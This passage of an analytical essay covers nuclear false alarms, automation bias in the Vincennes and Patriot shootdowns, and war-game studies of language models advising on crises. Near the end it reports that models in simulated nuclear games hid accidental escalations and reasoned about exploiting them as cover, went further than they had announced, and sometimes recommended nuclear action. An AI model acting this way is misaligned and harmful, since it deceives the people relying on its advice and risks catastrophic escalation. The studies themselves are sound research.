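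Hart and Goldwater called this a prudent and modest step, because aircraft have very few minutes to escape an attack and senior leaders must make many more decisions between starting the engines and sending the aircraft on a bombing mission. In terms of the rule, they were arguing that F was small and M was large. They were right about that, but the probability of an attack also matters, and the direct sensor feeds showed no missiles. On the earlier illustrative figures, that evidence would leave the probability at about 1 in 20,000 even in a crisis, which is half the lower threshold. SAC later made it a rule that the duty officer should normally compare the two displays first, which gave up very little protection because the comparison takes seconds.

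The June alerts were also less visible than the one in November 1979, when ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off. According to the National Security Archive, no fighters took off in June and the president's aircraft only taxied into position, although the Pacific Command's command aircraft did fly. Journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see an American alert in their own warning data and set off a chain reaction. An unnamed official could not rule it out and hoped that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

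After 1991 the United States took its bombers off day-to-day alert but kept nearly all its land-based missiles on alert, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. This removed one source of alarming signals. It also means that, unless a crisis has already put bombers back on alert, the United States can't ready them within minutes, an easily reversed step it took in 1980. It can still launch missiles within minutes, and that can't be reversed.

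### The dispute over launch under attack

The American war plan included a launch-under-attack option from 1 October 1979, at first for Minuteman missiles only. Planners expanded the option in the 1980s to include bombers and submarine missiles.

Odom objected that autumn in a memo that the National Security Archive obtained, writing that the warning system was "just not good enough" to establish that American missiles were under attack. He also disliked the targets, which were some conventional forces and Soviet silos that would already be empty. Striking them could provoke a major response without removing much of the threat. If the president then ordered a larger strike, the first explosions would destroy many of the American warheads arriving a few minutes later. Odom wanted the option cancelled, but his memo probably went no further than Brzezinski's desk.

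The false alarm of 9 November, a few weeks later, only partly supported Odom. The sensors, which were also part of the warning system, were good enough to reject a false attack, but he had doubted that they could confirm a real one, which is harder.

Analysts at the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas had been more confident. They said there was only an infinitesimal probability that two systems measuring different phenomena would give matching false alarms. That holds only if the two systems fail independently. With the 1 per cent chance of a common-cause failure assumed earlier, the probability of a real attack in a crisis would be at most about 9 per cent even if every sensor reported one, far below the 95 per cent required for a launch.

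Supporters of launch on warning mostly defended having the option rather than using it. In 1970 Harold Brown, later Carter's defense secretary, argued that the possibility of such a launch would make attacking the Minuteman fields "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition, because Soviet planners could not count on catching the missiles in their silos. Carl Builder and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that works for the US military, agreed in 1975 that the capability was worth developing as a deterrent. But they advised against announcing it as a policy, and they did not think saving the missiles was important enough to require a launch on warning. They also pointed out that anyone planning to use the option would have to decide when to consider launching and how much confidence the information had to provide. One possibility was to wait for confirmed nuclear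 explosions on American soil.

President Ronald Reagan later issued a similar directive. The United States would not rely irrevocably on launch on warning, but it would keep Soviet planners uncertain about what it might do.

The decision rule leaves out the benefit of deterrence because it applies only after an alarm has sounded. Deterrence still affects the result indirectly, since an option that deters attacks makes any given alarm less likely to be real. The more effectively it deters, the weaker the grounds for using it. The case for deterrence therefore depends on leaders being able to keep missiles ready to launch and then decline to launch them when a warning arrives.

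Blair doubted that they could, because he thought command posts and communications would probably collapse soon after a first strike. A president who waited might therefore lose the ability to retaliate, which raises M. If a president considered that loss as bad as starting a war by mistake, the threshold would fall from 95 per cent to 50 per cent. Arms Control Wonk (2007), a blog on nuclear policy, summarises Blair's conclusion that these limits bias the system towards launch on warning in practice, although official policy is not to rely on it.

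Blair also argued that adding launch on warning to the president's options in the late 1970s weakened an older safeguard, confirming that a Soviet attack was under way or had already happened. Procedures built for speed left no room for further checks on the president. Blair wanted to remove the option and build a command system that could survive an attack, which would reduce M. The same fear of losing its leadership led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter, a partly automated system for passing on launch orders.

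US Strategic Command, SAC's successor in charge of nuclear forces, rejects the phrase "hair trigger", saying it ignores the safeguards and deliberate steps that a launch requires. Those steps guard well against an unauthorised launch, but they offer less protection when a president gives a valid order because of a false warning.

Pentagon studies from the period partly support Blair. A 1978 study concluded that a president could decide to retaliate within a few minutes, but that policy shouldn't force any president to do so. A 1981 study found that no combination of equipment and procedure would allow a launch in time if submarine missiles struck the command system 3.5 minutes after the first one left the water. An option that can't work in the fastest attacks offers less protection, though it might still deter slower ones. Outsiders have a harder time judging whether the command system would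 survive long enough for a president to wait. The Pentagon classified one of Blair's studies of the question so highly that researchers haven't been able to find it.

### What Aegis recorded and what the crew believed

Captain Will Rogers of the cruiser Vincennes had less time than a president would. On 3 July 1988, he was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that fighters also used. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which contains Admiral Fogarty's inquiry, reconstructs the next seven minutes from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony.

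| | Recorded by Aegis | Believed or reported by key members of the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | Mode III, code 6760, which was the airliner's assigned code | Mode II, code 1100, which the ship associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Altitude | A steady climb, to about 12,400 feet just before firing and 13,500 feet at interception | A descent, to 7,800 feet in one operator's account |
| Speed | About 380 knots just before firing | About 445 knots in the same account |
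| Course | Inside a civil airway 20 miles wide | Off its route and moving into an attack position |

Some of the crew of the Vincennes avoided the others' mistakes. One officer stood and called out that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it. In the ship's radio warnings to the airliner, the crew read out correct, rising altitudes of 4,000, 7,000 and then 10,000 feet, shortly before other operators reported a descent.

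The transponder error probably began with a device that an operator had to steer by hand. It interrogated any aircraft within a chosen range, which did not move with the target. The operator had set it on the area around Bandar Abbas, so a military aircraft on the ground there may have answered. The signal appeared only briefly, but the target remained labeled an "F-14".

A navy psychiatrist and a physiologist attributed the reports of a descent to "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress reject data that conflict with what they expect. The operator who gave most of these reports had a display showing the aircraft climbing. The officer who passed them to Rogers also had a display showing the climb, but didn't look at it.

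The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* favours the other explanation, that the track number had been reassigned. Rogers asked about the airliner by its old number, 4474, and heard that the aircraft was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the navy jet that now had the number. The tapes partly fit this account, since an operator briefly selected track 4474 when it belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. But the track left the system about 40 seconds later, so the confusion would have had to happen quickly. Both explanations may be partly right.

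When the aircraft was 20 miles away, Rogers held off firing, against his adviser's request, because the ship had detected no radar signals from it. At about ten miles he had less than a minute to decide, and the aircraft was already within the 13-mile range of the missiles that Iranian aircraft carried. Either error would have killed many people. If he weighed the two errors equally, then under the rule he should have fired only if the aircraft was more than 50 per cent likely to be hostile.

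The navy's procedures made that judgement harder. Standing guidance labelled every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", so an aircraft had to show that it was harmless. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff defended Rogers partly on this basis. He argued that the contact would have counted as a possible enemy even without the F-14 label, and that the false report of a descent was unlikely to have been decisive. If the correct identification and altitude would not have changed the outcome, accurate sensors gave an airliner very little protection. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, also supported Rogers, but he thought the report of a descent may have been pivotal and ordered a correction to the guidance.

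On the frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, the captain judged that the aircraft was no threat. It was not flying towards his ship, so he had less to lose by being wrong. He did not share his assessment because he assumed that Aegis provided better information.

Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice over the airliner, and the Americans disputed the court's jurisdiction. The two governments told the court in August 1994 that they were negotiating, and they ended the case on 22 February 1996, according to the court's *Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988*. Under the *Settlement Agreement*, published by the court, the United States paid $131.8 million, of which $61.8 million was for the heirs of 248 Iranian victims, an average of about $249,000 per victim. The agreement recorded American "deep regret" and ruled out its use as a legal precedent. American officials told The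 Spokesman-Review that the other $70 million settled banking claims unrelated to the airliner. Iran's news agency reported that $30 million was for the lost aircraft, which the Americans denied.

### An F-16 fires on a Patriot radar

On 24 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the radar of an American Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired a missile that homes in on radar emissions. US Central Command, quoted in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*, said the missile damaged the radar and no Americans were hurt. Some accounts date the attack a day later and describe the whole battery as destroyed.

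The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that the F-16 pilot fired on the Patriot radar believing it was part of an enemy missile system. The attack could look like a deliberate attempt to disable a dangerous friendly system, because a Patriot had shot down a British Tornado the day before. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* also quotes another F-16 pilot who was glad to have "one radar they can't target us with any more". But on the Board's account, the pilot was responding to an automated system's apparent error without knowing that it was an error. Central Command did not know at the time why the radar had locked on.

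For a pilot who believes that an enemy is about to fire, M is the loss of the aircraft and perhaps the pilot's life, and the pilot has only seconds to decide. Other pilots still took reversible steps, such as releasing chaff (strips that confuse radar), manoeuvring sharply or asking controllers to make the Patriot break its lock. These steps carried some risk if the radar was hostile, but they did not endanger an American crew if it was friendly.

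Destroying one faulty system also doesn't fix the other copies in use. The coalition had about 60 Patriot firing units in the war, and nine days later another one shot down a US Navy jet. Commanders then barred the crews of every battery from using fully automatic firing, but crews could still use their radars to watch for Iraqi missiles.

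## Keeping operators able to overrule the machine

In principle, Patriot crews in 2003 could always stop their system from firing. Brookings notes that its manufacturer, Raytheon, described it as automated with a human override. Patriot missiles still shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew.

### What an override needs

To overrule a machine, operators need enough time to notice that something is wrong and act on it, and information from outside the machine to check its output against. They also need to know what the machine does badly and what each control does. They must be allowed to hold fire without asking a superior who can't answer in time. If they expect to be punished when they hold fire and turn out to be wrong, they will learn that accepting the machine's output is safer for them.

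A person can lack any of these and still be formally in charge. American air defences have long had to operate under "positive human control". But John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that nobody ever clearly defined the term. In practice, the army often treated "a warm body" at the console as enough.

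### The two operating modes

The Patriot's two modes differ most when an operator is unsure. Semi-automatic mode requires approval for each shot, so the system doesn't fire if the operator hesitates, but in automatic mode it fires unless the operator stops it. Operators can also abort a missile in flight.

Engineers adapted the Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American anti-missile system of the 1970s built to intercept the first missiles of a nuclear war. The Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in airspace full of aircraft, where a computer is more likely to misidentify an object. Early studies that Hawley worked on found the automatic mode unsuitable against aircraft, and when the army first fielded the Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use that mode.

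During the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step of an interception. The army was very pleased with the results. By 2002, its official guidance made automatic mode the default, according to CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*.

### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw it displayed as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

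The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains why the computer displayed that symbol. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, rather than just the ones Iraq was known to have, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them.

The crew did make one check. Military aircraft carry a device called identification friend or foe (IFF), which answers a coded radio signal. The crew interrogated the track and got no answer, for two reasons:

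- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. It had passed a ground check before take-off.
- The battery could send the encrypted signal, Mode 4, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used.

The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor. They may not have mattered, though, if the power failure had silenced every mode.

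The check was also weaker than it looked, because the computer already used the lack of an IFF reply as one of its criteria for a hostile missile, so the crew was partly looking at the same evidence again. A missing reply is weak evidence if IFF devices often fail. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many earlier exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

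Information from outside the battery would have been a better check, but the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. The inquiry thought a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

Sources differ on how much time they had. The British inquiry gives about one minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may count from different moments. The difference matters because a radio call might be possible in a minute but almost certainly not in ten seconds.

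In either case, a delay would probably have saved the Tornado, since the computer would have reclassified it once its flight path changed. But the army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The crew also believed a missile was about to hit them, so waiting must have seemed more dangerous than firing.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They had batteries leave the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

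On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, the officer supervising the batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. Hawley writes that the director only wanted to prepare. The director either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. When the missile switched on its own seeker near the expected target, a US Navy F/A-18 was there instead of a ballistic missile.

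In Hawley's later account, the Patriot's track was false from the start and the jet happened to be nearby. In 2007 he had given the usual explanation, that the Patriot misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile. If his later account is right, better aircraft recognition on the ground would have done little to prevent this shootdown.

The tactical director had the authority to hold fire, and the new procedure was a safeguard that gave him an extra chance to do so. But he did not know that his order would launch a missile, so the procedure in effect hid from him the decision he was making.

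An army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile in flight, arguing that he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, and that the crews in both shootdowns had done what the army trained them to do. The board may have been right about the evidence, but a reprimand would not have made the controls clearer for other directors.

### How bad was 18 per cent?

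Of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the war, nine were against ballistic missiles and two destroyed friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18 per cent. Ding's count of three incidents in 12 probably adds the F-16's attack on a Patriot radar. Eleven is a very small sample, so a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 2 to 52 per cent.

Patriots shot down about one coalition aircraft for every 20,000 sorties, so the risk to any one flight was small. But the Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error could kill someone.

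The 18 per cent figure is more useful to an operator deciding whether to overrule the machine, because it measures how often the target was friendly when a Patriot fired. A crew that expected one in five shots to be wrong would presumably have checked targets more carefully than one trained to trust the system without question.

### Why the crews trusted the system

The Board blamed poor identification equipment, weak links between air defence systems, and largely automatic operation. It called for more operator control, which would require new software, displays and training.

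Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory to study the operators' role. He worried about their "absolute trust in automation" and wondered how anyone could stay alert through nearly 24 hours of boredom before one minute of panic.

Hawley traced that trust to decisions made long before the war. Operational tests had shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training never covered the problem. The army put inexperienced people in key positions and trained them with what its own board called "rote drills". The drills taught crews to follow a procedure correctly but gave them little practice at noticing when it didn't fit. The board concluded that the Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

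Hawley's best-known conclusion is that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. A crew that can't tell a good classification from a bad one will approve both. CSET adds that in some of the 2003 incidents the Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the mistaken shot. Requiring an operator's approval is therefore not enough to prevent mistaken shots.

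Hawley had a stake in this conclusion, since he had warned the army about the automatic mode in a 1992 paper, to no effect. But the army's board and the Defense Science Board reached much the same view of the training. One of the army's investigators told him that the 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened.

### What changed afterwards

The quickest reform came after the F/A-18 was lost, when the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved the shot. Patriot units did not fire again during the war.

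This rule protected pilots, but Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission, so it effectively took the Patriot out of use. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that needed intercepting. The absence of further accidents is therefore little evidence of whether the rule would have worked under attack. The Air Force still held the authority to give permission in 2017.

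The slower reforms were meant to make crews better at judging the system. The army planned a fire coordination centre at battalion level, modelled on the Navy's combat information centres, because two people in a van no longer seemed enough. It tested the idea in 2006 along with new software. Hawley's team found that the test unit completed its training events without reaching the required standard, and that simulated friendly-fire shootdowns were still far too common. Those who requested the software's release mostly ignored these problems.

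By 2017 the army had accepted that the Patriot could be wrong, which Hawley considered perhaps the most important change. It had added oversight of firing decisions, included situations like those of 2003 in training, and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But training was not much longer, and routine personnel moves still took operators out of the job before they became truly proficient. Similar errors kept appearing in tests, especially when something unexpected happened. This is the most worrying finding, because operators mostly need to overrule a machine in situations nobody has rehearsed.

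Giving people a larger role doesn't remove the problem either. The Navy's Aegis system can also fire automatically, but CSET describes a Navy culture that favours human decisions, with several sailors able to identify a track by hand. The crew of the Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, still misread accurate data. Institutions can also discourage caution. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that IFF equipment might be faulty, then told crews to assume that a contact that didn't reply was an enemy if time was short.

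In December 2024 the cruiser Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18s and destroyed one, although both aviators survived. Navy investigators blamed a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment (Seck, 2025, *Five minutes of chaos*). In March 2026 Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es (Britzky, Regan and colleagues, 2026, *Three US fighter jets accidentally shot down by Kuwaiti air defenses*). All six crew members ejected safely. The first official statement gave no cause, so it is not evidence for or against automation.

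### Experiments on trusting and distrusting AI

Experiments can measure how often people wrongly accept a machine's advice, which accident reports can't show because investigators mostly study the cases that ended badly. Experiments can also measure algorithm aversion, which means relying on a machine's output less than its accuracy warrants.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they judged ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst, which the researchers described as extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer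 after receiving it.

People with the least background in AI switched their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with somewhat more background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. The researchers argue that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while more knowledge teaches them its limits.

This is plausible, but switching can reflect good advice as well as automation bias, so a lower rate could mean better judgement or just stubbornness. Skill at the task also seems to matter about as much as knowledge of AI. People who got every practice round right switched 18 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right.

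In Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 236 cadets at the US Military Academy did the same task. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison used only the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice.

| | Cadets | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
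| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all rounds analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as an estimated share of rounds with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, as a share of all rounds analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely to follow bad advice. They also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5 against 4.6 per cent), while the description made little difference to the public. This is probably the most encouraging result, because operators should respond to evidence of reliability.

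The evidence that military training caused the difference is much weaker. The cadets were volunteers, took the survey three years later and knew more about AI. They were also far better at the task, while the public scored 52 per cent, barely better than guessing between two answers. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and AI background, but they accept that they can't identify its cause.

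The aversion figures look less solid. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 702 people did five easier rounds each, with AI advice in about 45 per cent of them. That gives roughly 1,580 rounds with advice, and the analysis contains 1,592. The cadets' total is similarly close to their number of rounds with advice. The analysis therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. If so, Kahn and colleagues counted some people who were right from the start and kept their answer as averse to the algorithm, and the true rate of aversion is lower than 44 or 45 per cent.

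Kahn and colleagues also cite the Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion, because the crew rejected correct output from Aegis. But key members of the crew misread the system rather than distrusted it, so the example doesn't fit well.

A survey like this can show whether a change in wording or background makes people rely on advice more, but not how often a crew under fire will make the same mistake. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, while a Patriot crew sees the computer's classification first and may never form an independent view. The advice was often wrong, whereas people tend to become less watchful with automation that is nearly always right. Nobody in the survey was tired, afraid or answerable to a commander. The survey also did not test for errors of omission, in which an operator misses a threat because the machine raised no alarm. The 8 per cent figure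 for cadets is therefore probably a poor guide to crews in combat, and may well be too low.

### Can human review keep up?

Many critics think human review becomes a formality once machines work fast enough. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people using Maven, the American military's AI targeting software, matched the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 staff in 2003. At the same output, that leaves about a hundredth as much human time for each target. The software does much of the work the larger staff did, but fewer people are left to notice its mistakes.

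Repetition can make operators less attentive even when they have enough time. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) gives the example of a radiotherapy machine that often halted with obscure error messages. Its operators got used to pressing a key to continue, dozens or hundreds of times a day, and one unknowingly gave a patient repeated overdoses.

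Better technology may make it harder for operators to overrule the machine. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026) draws on an argument by the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop watching it and lose the skills to take over. A lower error rate therefore won't reduce accidents as much as engineers expect, though less reliable systems aren't necessarily safer overall, since they also produce more errors to catch.

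Lack of time doesn't always explain why human review fails. Kahn and colleagues think the results of Lavender, an AI system that Israel used to propose targets in Gaza, reflected the confidence levels that commanders had chosen to accept. They think early reports that officers had only seconds to review targets were probably wrong. If so, more time would not have helped reviewers much, because they lacked the authority to change a threshold set by their superiors.

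Pfaff proposes assessing "cognitive fit", meaning how well the people, software and procedures together suit the situation. Commanders would keep asking whether the system presents the relevant facts clearly, whether its explanations are plausible in context, and whether anyone revises those explanations in response to feedback. This is sensible for a planning staff with hours to work, but a crew with ten seconds to decide has no time for it. Pfaff offers no experiment showing that it improves decisions.

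Hawley is more pessimistic about fast systems and considers it unreasonable in many respects to expect people to supervise a complex automated weapon reliably. He accepts a high level of automation against a mass missile attack because it would overwhelm human operators. Where people do supervise a system, he wants them to learn from experience when to trust it and to train on hard cases until they understand how it works. CSET adds that operators may need to requalify when the technology changes.

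Interface design can also help if it prompts users to verify an answer independently, according to research reviewed by Kahn and colleagues, but overly simple or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. The Patriot's interface could have shown the Tornado's missing IFF reply as one of the computer's reasons, so that the crew didn't mistake it for separate confirmation. For the F/A-18, a warning that any launcher brought to ready would fire at once might have been enough.

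## Whether to use AI advice during the crisis itself

When an automated system may have failed, commanders could consult another AI system, most likely a language model. Language models are trained on large amounts of text and can summarise reports, compare explanations or propose courses of action. They answer in seconds, which matters when a president has only minutes to decide.

The usefulness of an AI model's advice depends largely on the data it receives. If an officer in November 1979 had given a model only NORAD's display data, it would probably have produced a fluent summary of the false attack, giving the officer a second report from the same faulty source. A model with the direct sensor feeds could have pointed out that they contradicted the display, but officers did that themselves within a minute by comparing screens. A model might be more useful for advice on what to do next,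 which researchers have mostly tested with war games and hypothetical questions.

### Eight simulated nations

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had language models run eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days, with one model playing all eight nations in each game. Every day, each nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, from trade talks to nuclear attack. The five models, all long outdated, were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. Each model played ten games that started from a neutral scenario, ten from an invasion and ten from a cyberattack.

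The researchers scored each action −2 for de-escalation, 0 for keeping the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violent escalation and 60 for nuclear escalation. They added up each nation's points for the day and averaged the totals across nations. In the neutral scenario, the average was 20.9 for GPT-3.5, 9.8 for GPT-4, 4.8 for Claude 2.0 and 4.4 for Llama-2-Chat. No model significantly de-escalated over the games in any scenario. Some scores jumped by more than half in a single day, and the researchers could not predict the pattern of these jumps.

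The average scores look worse than they are because the scale weights escalation more heavily than de-escalation. One violent action cancels out 14 de-escalatory ones, and a nation that made one peace offer and one show of force every day would still score above zero. The counts of nuclear actions don't depend on the scale, and they are more worrying. GPT-3.5 took about 1.2 nuclear actions per game in the neutral scenario, which began with no attacks, and GPT-4-Base took about 20. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 took none in any scenario.

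The models could de-escalate on every turn, so the game did test whether they would. It did not include accidents or false alarms.

### A misfire, with human players for comparison

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, came closer to testing the response to a failure. They put 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, through a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. They then ran the same game with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, 80 times each. In the first move, the players advised the president on how to use a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they learned that the president had used it regardless of their advice, that it had misfired, and that there were casualties among China's maritime militia. The players then planned a response to China's reaction.

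The game offered 21 actions over the two moves. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the human teams did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models resembled people less on this measure. After the misfire, all three models chose to increase defence production more often than people did, but they shared no other clear tendency.

The researchers also estimated how likely a team was to act aggressively after the misfire, given what it had done before:

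| | If aggressive in the first move | If de-escalatory in the first move |
|---|---|---|
| Human teams | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 86% |

Human teams that began with restraint were somewhat more likely than GPT-4 to keep to it, but the difference is within the margin of error. Most of these teams still turned aggressive, so human judgement isn't a very reassuring baseline. Because every team faced the misfire, the game can't show how much it changed their behaviour. The players also knew that the weapon had failed, whereas officers checking an alarm have to work this out under uncertainty.

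The models were poor at simulating debate among staff. Their simulated players rarely disagreed, and describing all of them as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change their choices. A commander who asked such a model to simulate a range of advisers might get the same opinion from all of them.

### Changing the settings and instructions

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested whether ordinary users could make the advice less escalatory. They replayed the neutral version of Rivera and colleagues' game with a small model, Mistral-7B, ten times for each change. One change lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. The others added fewer than 50 words to the instructions.

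| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Short summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Instruction to balance goals against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to consider de-escalation strategies | 2.76 | 57% |

The de-escalation instruction also eliminated nuclear actions, which had averaged 0.08 per nation per game. Escalation still increased over the 14 days, but the daily score reached 6.5 instead of 11.1. Elbaum and Panter concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security were premature.

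That conclusion goes further than their results. They chose Mistral-7B as a hard test because it had little safety training, but its score before any changes was already lower than GPT-4's in the original study. More importantly, they didn't test accidents or false information. An instruction to de-escalate may make a model reluctant to act on any threat, real or false. To show that the advice had become better as well as milder, they would have to test whether the model responded differently to real and false attacks.

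### Accidents in a simulated nuclear crisis

Of these studies, only Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, built accidents into the game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose their actual move. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The nuclear level began with merely announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. Whenever a side chose an option at that level, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the program would replace it with one up to three steps higher. Only that side learned that the escalation was an accident.

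Accidental escalations occurred in 18 of the 21 games. The models' instructions prompted them to consider explaining these accidents in a public statement, but none ever told its opponent that an escalation was unintended. Some instead looked for ways to benefit from the accidents. GPT-5.2 reasoned that its accident might make it look dangerously unpredictable, and Claude reasoned that an accident could give cover for a deliberate nuclear move.

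The models' opponents mistook the accidents for deliberate aggression. Payne compares this to the well-known human error of explaining other people's behaviour by their character and ignoring their circumstances. Their assumption was also partly reasonable, because the models often deliberately went further than they had announced.

Three games reached all-out nuclear war, two of them by accident. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one of those two and a series of limited nuclear strikes in the other, but the program raised both choices to all-out war. In some footnotes, Payne still describes all-out war as GPT-5.2's choice, which shows how easily an observer can mistake an accident for a decision.

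One scenario also resembled a false alarm, although Payne didn't design it as one. Both sides received the same intelligence that the opponent was preparing a nuclear strike and might launch within hours. Claude opened one of these games by returning its forces to their starting positions. It noted that confidence in the intelligence was only moderate, and that acting on a mistake could set off the exchange it wanted to prevent. In another game, Gemini launched an all-out attack on the fourth turn because it thought the time to strike first was running out. According to Gemini, its opponent was already using nuclear weapons by then, so it wasn't relying on the intelligence alone. Two games are little more than anecdotes, but no other study here comes as close to testing how a model responds to a false warning.

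In Payne's games, deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more likely to use nuclear weapons. It used them in 17 per cent of open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. The deadline games also had different storylines, so Payne can't fully separate the two effects. But a missile warning always comes with a deadline, so a model that has shown restraint only in tests without one may not show it in a real alarm.

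### Asking the same question five times

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, replaced the game with single multiple-choice questions. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country the model advised and adding sentences that increased the pressure. Eight models answered each prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers.

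In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Random guessing would have produced 40 per cent. Nearly all of these answers were threats, and every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers.

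The inconsistency is more troubling for anyone who wants a second opinion. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent of these prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. A commander who asked twice could be advised to make a nuclear threat the first time and to hold back the second.

The models ran at a temperature of 1. A lower setting would presumably make their answers more uniform, but that would hide their uncertainty without improving their advice. Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

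Jensen and colleagues report no separate results for accidents or false alarms. Their models could choose restraint but could not ask for more information, which is usually the right first step when an alarm is in doubt.

### How much depends on the menu and the prompt

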